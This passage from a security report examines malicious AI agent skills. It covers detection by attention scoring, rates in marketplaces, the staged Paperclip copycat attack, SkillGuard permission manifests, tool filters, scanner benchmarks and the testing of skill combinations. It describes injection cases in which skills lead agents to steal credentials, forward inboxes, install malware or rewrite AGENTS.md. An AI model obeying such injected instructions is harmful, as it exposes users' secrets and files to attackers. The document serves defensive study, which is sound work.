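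The small model's choice relies on attention, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token affects what a language model computes next. Etteib and colleagues reasoned that an injected instruction can work only if the model pays attention to it. Their method has four steps:

1. A program splits the skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
2. A model with half a billion parameters reads the skill, followed by a short prompt about its instructions.
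3. The program averages the attention that each token of the skill receives from the tokens of that closing prompt, using the model's last four layers. It then adds up these averages within each passage.
4. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the five passages with the highest totals and judges whether each contains a malicious instruction.

The researchers also had DeepSeek read the skills in full for comparison. Two of the researchers then independently read 359 flagged skills in full. They classified 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive tools, such as those for security testing, and 27 as false alarms. The other 121 remained in dispute.

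The reported precision of 83% (131 of 158) excludes both the disputed skills and the offensive tools. Precision would be 47% if every disputed skill were harmless and 90% if every one were malicious. The attention-based method found 109 of the 131, and the full reading found the other 22.

Of the 131 malicious skills, 49 were barely disguised, and some had words like "stealer" in their titles. The other 82 were disguised as useful tools. Etteib and colleagues labelled each of these with one main goal.

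| Main goal of the hidden skills | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steal passwords, keys or other secrets | 35 | 43% |
| Install malware | 34 | 41% |
| Disable safety controls | 4 | 5% |
| Monitor the user's conversations | 4 | 5% |
| Connect the agent to an attacker's server | 3 | 4% |
| Plant further hidden instructions | 2 | 2% |

One skill in the first group was described as preparing software for release. Without asking for approval, it uploaded every project file that might hold a password or key to a location labeled as shared team storage. A stock-analysis skill sent every request through a server that the attacker controlled, which let the attacker read the requests and change the replies. That attack needed only one line of settings, so a reviewer looking for malicious code could easily miss it.

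The 131 cases amount to about one skill in 1,000. The rate was 0.16% on ClawHub and 0.08% on Lobehub, and the scan flagged nothing on skills.sh. The skills.sh result is weak evidence of safety because the sample included only 2,512 of its skills. At the overall rate, a sample of that size would contain two or three malicious skills on average, and it could contain none by chance.

The true number is probably higher. In a laboratory test, the same settings caught only 11 of 21 injected skills. The method also does not target malicious code in separate scripts.

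Two other studies found similar rates. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills in seven registries and flagged 620. Two reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of all the skills scanned. Ou and colleagues cite a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills out of 98,380 (0.16%) by observing what the skills did. These rates are far below the rate in ClawHub's first weeks, partly because the larger scans cover marketplaces that ClawHavoc did not flood. ClawHub has also removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

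### How many flagged skills are malicious

Automatic scanners flag a much larger share of skills. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the marketplaces' own checks marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Most of the flagged skills are probably harmless. If nearly half of ClawHub's skills were malicious, the larger scans would have missed almost all of them.

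Scanners raise false alarms partly because useful skills often do things that look dangerous. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%. The researchers read the highest-scoring ones and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners. Many of the false alarms in *MalSkills* were ordinary skills that download and install software.

Scanners also disagree about which skills are suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. A marketplace that treats any single alert as proof would label almost a third of these skills malicious.

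Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much the surrounding project explains why a skill is flagged as high risk. They sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and a repository, using only skills that two scanners had both flagged, and could download the repository for 2,887 pairs. They gave a language model excerpts from the skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files, and used it to assess whether the skill matched the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.

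Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious. For example, a command that sends files to a server may look like theft when the skill is viewed in isolation but makes sense in a project that provides backups. This is good evidence that a scanner alert alone is a weak sign of malice, at least for skills hosted on GitHub.

However, the 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, and nobody confirmed that the 15 were malicious. The analysis also left out ClawHub, where the best-known attacks took place, because skills there have no GitHub repository to examine.

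The number of malicious skills that the analysis wrongly cleared is also uncertain. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. With a sample this small, up to 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious, at 95% confidence. An attacker could also copy a real project and its skills, so that the skill matches the project around it.

### Copied skills that turned malicious

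An attacker did this on skills.sh in July 2026, according to *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* by the security company Zenity, whose researchers found the campaign. The attacker copied the full source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's own skills, which were useful and harmless.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
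| 2 July | The attacker creates the copied project |
| 5 July | The copied skills, still harmless, appear on skills.sh with installs |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the project |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to the skills, which are already on the marketplace's list of trending skills |
| 1 August | Zenity's researchers notice the skills |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the listings and repositories |

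The setup guide told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched for more than 100 kinds of file that may hold passwords or keys, and sent their contents to the attacker.

The main skill files still described ordinary work. The harmful command was in the separate setup guide, which the agent was supposed to open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. This staged loading let the attacker keep the command out of the file a reviewer would probably read first. The skills also referred to one another, so a harmless-looking planning skill could lead the agent to the malicious guide.

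A review on 5 July would have found nothing wrong with these skills. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the content changes between the check and the use. Skills.sh was especially exposed because its tool fetches whatever the GitHub repository contains at installation.

ClawHub is less exposed to this kind of change. After the February campaign, it began scanning every new skill automatically and rescanning all active skills daily, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. It allows harmless skills, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that the scan first computes each skill's fingerprint and checks for a match in VirusTotal's database. Any edit changes the fingerprint, so an earlier verdict does not carry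 over to the new version.

Even a daily scan covers only the files in the skill. If a skill downloads a program from elsewhere, the attacker can replace that program without changing the skill or its fingerprint.

Someone other than the developer can also take over a listed skill. If the developer renames their GitHub account, another person may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository that the marketplace still lists. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories vulnerable to this kind of takeover, containing 121 skills. The most popular had 2,032 downloads. The researchers kept the old account names reserved so that no attacker could register them.

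Removing a listing does not remove copies people have already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users of the Paperclip skills have to delete them by hand. Someone who installed the skills before 11 July may have a harmless copy, unless they updated it later.

The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Defenders identified one in less than two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed available for about three weeks.

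### What an install count can show

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole Paperclip family. Zenity stresses that this is not the number of users. The same person can install a skill on several computers or reinstall it after an update, and automated systems may install it every time they run.

The total also appears to count many installations several times. On 11 July, the family's leading skill had 7,800 installs on the trending list, and its six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, several of the skills had close to 300,000 installs each. This pattern is consistent with people usually installing all six at once. If so, the total of 1.7 million would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set, by an unknown number of people.

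An attacker could also inflate the install counter, since the marketplace relies on reports from its own installation tool. Zenity does not say this happened, but one of the copied project's skills showed 2,264 installs when the project was three days old, so the possibility is worth checking.

Installation was also not enough for the setup guide to do harm. The probability of harm after an installation is a product of three probabilities:

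P(harm) = P(activated) × P(guide opened | activated) × P(command run | guide opened)

If the three values were 50%, 50% and 80%, a fifth of installations would lead to harm, or 60,000 out of 300,000. If they were 10%, 10% and 50%, one in 200 would, or 1,500. The higher estimate may be closer for people who did not yet have Paperclip, since they would need the setup guide. The formula leaves out harm from code elsewhere in the project, which could run without the guide.

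Zenity's sandbox tests confirmed that the attack worked: the malware collected credentials, and the attacker's server supplied the program. The tests did not measure any of the three probabilities among real users. The ClawHub reports and the large marketplace scans counted malicious skills but did not measure how often agents activated them.

Laboratory results cannot fill this gap because SkillsBench and *Skill-Inject* both gave agents skills that suited the task, whereas someone who installs a skill out of curiosity may never ask for anything that needs it.

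The share of malicious listings is also a poor measure of risk, because a few skills receive most of the attention. Holzbauer and colleagues found that only 755 of 62,219 skills from skills.sh had more than 1,000 installs. Malicious skills do no harm if nobody installs them, but one popular family could affect thousands of people. To estimate the number of victims, researchers would need logs of which version of a skill the agent read, whether it opened the harmful file and which commands it ran.

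## Tests of safeguards

Selective activation controls which instructions an agent reads but does not limit which tools it can call. In the sales task, 197 skills stay inactive, yet the agent can still call any tool in the harness. If it has a calendar tool, it can cancel a meeting without activating a calendar skill. Preventing this requires removing the tool or blocking the call.

### Powers a skill never declared

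In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li and colleagues define A as the set of all actions the agent can take and D as the set of actions a skill declares in its description and header. The format doesn't confine an active skill to D, so its instructions can direct the agent to do anything in A. The skill's undeclared powers are A \ D, the actions in A that are not in D.

For the email subtask, the sets might look like this in a coding agent with ordinary settings:

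| Action | In D (declared by the mailing skill) | In A (possible for the agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the manager in the staff directory | Yes | Yes |
| Send a message with an attachment | Yes | Yes |
| Read unrelated files in the user's folders | No | Yes |
| Run a script that contacts an outside server | No | Yes |
| Edit AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at startup | No | Yes |

The last action can have the longest effect, because any instruction the mailing skill adds to AGENTS.md stays in the context of later tasks, even when the skill is inactive or the user has deleted it.

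In December 2025, security researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the danger with a skill advertised as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning ordinary output to the agent. Users who approved the converter had no reason to expect that they were also allowing it to encrypt their files.

A skill's author can declare a narrower set of tools in the optional "allowed-tools" field, but the specification does not require products to enforce it. Claude Code uses the field when it authorises tool calls, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. A company could therefore review a skill in one product, see the restriction work, and deploy it in another where the restriction has no effect.

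A sandbox reduces A itself by cutting off access to files or the network, but an agent without network access needs a separate tool to send the email. A skill that runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API runs with the user's own privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes.

### Permissions attached to each skill

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built a permission system for skills, modelled on the one for Android apps. It works as follows:

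1. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists permissions such as reading files or posting data to the web. For each permission, the manifest specifies whether to allow the action, ask the user or deny it. It can also set limits, such as allowing access only to files in the current project.
2. When the agent loads the skill, SkillGuard adds these entries to the policy for the session.
3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard identifies the permission that the call needs and checks it against the policy.
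4. If the call runs a command, a second model reads the command and any script it uses, and lists the permissions they need. SkillGuard blocks the command if this analysis fails.

In one test case, a skill for editing Word documents contained an extra instruction to run a backup script that would have sent the document to an attacker's server. The skill's manifest did not grant permission to post data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script without relying on the agent to recognise the trick.

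The main experiment used 50 cases from *Skill-Inject*, each with a contextual and an obvious injection. The table shows results without and with SkillGuard. Task success covers only contextual-injection runs in which the files needed for scoring were not destroyed.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
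| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard reduced successful contextual attacks by about two fifths and successful obvious attacks by half. It also reduced the number of useful tasks Codex completed from 40 to 32. Pan and colleagues describe this loss of one in five as slight, and suggest that some manifests lacked permissions the legitimate work needed.

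The attacks that got through used permissions the skill already had. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding uses the same permissions as sending, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it. Another was an instruction for the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which needs only ordinary editing permissions.

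The report-mailing skill has the same weakness. A permission to send email would let it email a stranger as well as the manager, so it should name the allowed recipients or at least the company's domain. Pan and colleagues propose similar limits on web addresses. They also report that their list of protected objects covers 99.93% of those mentioned in 1,260 public skills, but a permission can still be too broad, as in the forwarding attack.

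The researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the clean skills before adding the injections, so the experiment resembles an attack on a skill that someone has already reviewed. An attacker who publishes a new skill would also write its manifest, and could list the permissions the attack needs.

Pan and colleagues also automatically approved every declared permission that needed confirmation. A careful user might refuse some of these and stop more attacks, but a user who approves everything would get only the protection measured here. They measured task success on skills that contained injections, so some tasks may have failed because the agent gave up after SkillGuard blocked the injected step. A run with clean skills would show how much SkillGuard lowers task success in everyday use.

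SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Its effect on run time depended on what the agent did after a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop, and its average run time fell from 338 to 193 seconds, while Codex tended to make a new plan, and its average rose from 190 to 365 seconds.

### Choosing tools before reading untrusted text

A manifest sets the same limits on a skill for every task, but the harness can also set limits for each task. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for attacks on agents and defences against them, included an early version of this defence called a tool filter. The model is first given only the user's request and the available tools, and picks the tools the task is likely to need. The harness removes the others before the agent opens any files, emails or web pages that an attacker could have written.

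For the sales request, the model might keep the spreadsheet reader, the slide writer, the staff directory and the mail tool. If hidden text in the spreadsheet contained an instruction to delete the sales folder, the agent would have no tool to do it. But the agent could still follow an instruction to email the spreadsheet to a stranger, because the task needs the mail tool. The filter blocks only attacks that need a tool the task does not.

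Filtering also requires narrow tools. Many coding agents have a single tool that can run any command, so a filter that keeps this tool barely limits what the agent can do. SkillGuard avoids this problem by having a model break each command down into separate permissions.

Skills make choosing tools harder. The sales request does not mention the staff directory, so the agent learns that it needs the directory only when it reads the mailing skill's body. The model may leave the directory out if it picks tools before reading the body, but an injected skill can influence the choice if it picks them afterwards. A reviewed manifest can avoid both problems, because the harness can read the list of permissions without showing the model the skill's instructions.

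An agent can also find that it needs another skill partway through a task, as in the earlier example of missing figures in a PDF. Nothing in the request suggested a PDF reader, so the filter has probably removed it.

Later systems control individual actions more finely than a filter that removes whole tools. Pan and colleagues describe Progent (2025) as a programmable layer that applies fixed rules to each tool call. In their own experiment, Codex completed fewer tasks when its permissions were listed in advance, which they attribute to missing permissions, including for actions that follow from another action. But the list was written for the skill rather than the task, and the experiment did not separate permissions that became necessary during a task from those the manifest writers had overlooked. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the tool filter.

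A harness could let the agent request another tool midway through a task. By then the agent has read untrusted text, so an attacker may have prompted the request. As a compromise, the harness could automatically grant tools that only read the user's files, but ask the user before granting any tool that sends data, deletes data or runs code. In the sales task, the agent could then open the PDF without waiting for approval. Some risk remains because the agent already has the mail tool and could send whatever it reads.

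### Screening skills before installation

Permissions limit what a bad skill can do, whereas screening is meant to keep it from being installed. Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The table shows five of the configurations.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
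| Cisco, rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk, rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal, many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that caught most malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones. A language model can infer a skill's purpose, but a harmless skill may have good reason to install software or ask for a password. Fixed rules mainly detect recognisable code, so they may miss an attack written in ordinary sentences. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but only 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of skills with malicious instructions, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them.

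The ranking changed when Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 malicious skills that came from real marketplaces. VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. Most of the real skills told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal recognised the malware in nearly all of these but caught only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials. Its high rate therefore comes mainly from detecting a few large campaigns.

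Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, found even less variety in these samples. Removing duplicates left 193 of the 703 skills, and they could confirm only 148 as malicious. They then tested six scanners on skills from seven datasets. The best scanner in use at a marketplace, Cisco's with the model Qwen3.6, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of benign ones.

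Skill-vetter, a community-made skill that guides a coding agent through a review, did better overall. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. If one skill in 1,000 is malicious, as assumed earlier, it would still flag about 68 harmless skills for each malicious one it caught.

Yang and colleagues excluded skills with legitimate aims but risky behaviour, and skills whose intent they could not determine. A marketplace has to decide about such skills too, so its error rates could be higher than those in the study.

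As in the marketplace scans, many false alarms came from sensitive actions that the skill legitimately needed. Some attacks were missed even though the scanner found the malicious instruction, because it rated the instruction as minor or a later review step dismissed the finding. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompts to address these errors. This improved its F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

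Scanners also have to work on skills unlike those their developers used. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-billion-parameter model trained to score each SKILL.md for maliciousness. In one test, the malicious skills belonged to attack families absent from the training data. In the other, all the skills came from collections that the training data did not include. The table shows results at each detector's default threshold.

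| Detector | New attack families, caught | New attack families, false alarms | New sources, caught | New sources, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained word-based classifier | 94.6% | 8.9% | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, rules | 10.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

SkillScreen detected new attacks well, but its false alarms rose elevenfold on new sources. One of those sources had pairs of skills that differed only in one command, which checked free disk space in the harmless version and deleted files in the malicious one. SkillScreen flagged both versions in all 90 pairs, while GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones. SkillScreen had probably learned more about how the skills in its training data looked than about what dangerous commands do.

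With a threshold chosen in advance to catch 99% of malicious skills, as a marketplace might want, SkillScreen flagged 20–24% of benign skills from familiar sources and 56–64% of those from new ones. Nearly all the benign skills used to set the threshold for the new-source test came from one dataset. Huang and colleagues conclude that SkillScreen needs training on benign skills from more sources. GPT-5.5 could review the flagged skills and clear most false alarms, but would also clear many real attacks.

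SkillScreen reads only SKILL.md, so it cannot detect harm that exists only in a script. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) instead runs each skill in a sandbox. It first identifies what the skill might misuse, then writes a suitable task and supplies the necessary files, including fake credentials. For example, a skill that organises files might look harmless until the folder contains passwords.

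This method caught 88% of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8% of 50 benign ones. The best of six static baselines caught 70% and wrongly flagged 12%. The sample is small, so each percentage could be off by ten points or more. Attackers can also revise a skill until it passes a scanner, so results on a fixed set of skills may overstate the protection.

### Safety rules in a skill that may stay inactive

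A skill can also contain a safety rule. For example, the company's data-protection skill might forbid sending customer figures outside the company. The rule has no effect on an email if the agent never activates the skill, or activates it only after sending the email.

This danger is inferred from missed activation, not measured for safety rules. Agents opened no skill in about 27% of the SkillsBench runs described earlier, even though every installed skill suited the task. They may miss a safety skill more often. For example, a request to email slides points to the mailing skill but does not mention data protection, and the agent can finish the email without the data protection rule.

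The rule works with probability P(activated in time) × P(followed | activated in time). If these two probabilities were 70% and 90%, the agent would follow the rule for 63% of emails. Placing the rule in the permanent instructions would raise the first probability to 100%, and the agent would then follow it for 90% of emails. A 50-token rule adds only 1,500 tokens over 30 model calls, and caching could lower their price.

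Permanent instructions still work only if the model follows them. In *Skill-Inject*, agents took about a quarter of the forbidden actions even though the ban was in the system prompt. A skill with permission to write files may also be able to change a rule in AGENTS.md. Li and colleagues recommend making such files read-only during normal work and asking the user to confirm any change.

A check outside the model does not depend on the model retaining or following the rule. For example, the harness can compare the recipient's address with a list of permitted domains before the mail tool sends anything. This check works the same way even if the data-protection skill is inactive or a handover between agents has weakened the rule. However, it has to cover every way of sending data. If the agent can also upload files through a script, a check on the mail tool alone is easy to bypass.

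Programs cannot check every rule. A harness can reject an outside address, but it cannot easily determine whether a slide reveals more than the manager needs to know. A second model can assess this. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a related defence in which a guardian model mediates the agent's use of skills. A guardian can also make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to influence the text it reads.

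For the sales task, the mail tool's check is the best place for the ban on outside recipients. A short reminder to limit what the slides reveal belongs in the permanent instructions. The data-protection skill can hold longer guidance, such as how to anonymise a customer table, because missing that guidance would usually do less damage if the agent failed to activate the skill.

### Testing combinations of skills

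Skills that pass every test alone can be unsafe together. Suppose the Excel skill can read all finance files but cannot send anything, and the mailing skill can send email but can read only the slides. If both are active in the same session, the agent can read a confidential file and email it.

Separate permissions don't necessarily prevent this. SkillGuard checks actions against one policy for the session, and each loaded skill adds its entries to that policy. The mailing skill could therefore apparently use a permission that only the Excel skill had declared. Giving each skill its own subagent and policy would keep the permissions apart, though the main agent could still pass confidential data from one subagent to another.

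Lan and Xiao's audit would not find such a problem, because it enables only one skill at a time. Testing every combination is impractical even in a library of moderate size. With 200 skills and one to three active at once, the number of possible sets is:

200 + (200 × 199)/2 + (200 × 199 × 198)/6 = 200 + 19,900 + 1,313,400 = 1,333,500

Codex took an average of 190 seconds per run without SkillGuard. At that rate, running each set once would take about eight years of machine time. If the order of activation matters, the number of cases to test rises to 7,920,400. A tester would also need about 300 runs of each set, all without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that the set fails in less than 1% of runs.

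Testing all 19,900 pairs is more manageable. A run with three active skills covers three pairs, so about 6,700 well-chosen runs could cover them all. A failed run would need follow-up tests to find the pair responsible. This method can miss failures that require a specific combination of three skills or appear only with a particular task.

A company can cut the number further by starting with the combinations that could do the most damage. If 30 skills can read confidential data and 15 others can send data outside the company, they form 450 dangerous pairs, or 2.3% of the total. Pairs in which one skill reads text from strangers and the other can delete files or run code deserve the same priority, as do pairs with conflicting instructions.

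Frequent combinations also matter, because even rare failures add up over many runs. The company should test the Excel, PowerPoint and mailing skills together if employees use all three together every week. When someone edits the mailing skill, the company has to repeat only the tests that include it. There are still 19,901 possible sets of up to three skills that include the mailing skill, but only 199 of them are pairs.

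Tests that give the agent a fixed set of active skills leave out how the agent arrived at that set. SkillSec-Eval, a framework proposed in *Agent Skill Security* (2026), also covers admission to the library, search and the planner's choice of skill. To find out which sets occur in practice, a company needs logs that record selection as well as actions:

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
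| The list of skills and descriptions the model saw | Was the right skill missing or its description cut short? |
| The router's ranking, if there is a router | Did the router discard a skill the task needed? |
| Each activation, with its time and the skill's version | Which skills were active together, and in what order? |
| Supporting files, scripts and web pages used, with a fingerprint of each | Did any instructions or code come from outside the reviewed skill? |
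| Each tool call, the files it read and where it sent data | Which powers did the agent use, and had a skill declared them? |
| Blocked calls and user approvals | Did a safeguard stop an attack or ordinary work? |

The fingerprints need to cover outside material because it can change while the skill's own files stay the same. Li and colleagues describe a test in which security researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents through a skill that directed the agents to a web page. The researchers put harmful instructions on the page after the skill had passed review.

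Logs should also show which available skills were inactive when the agent took a risky action. A company could then count how many emails with customer data the agent sent while its data-protection skill was inactive, and use that count to replace the assumed 70% activation rate in the earlier calculation with a measured one.
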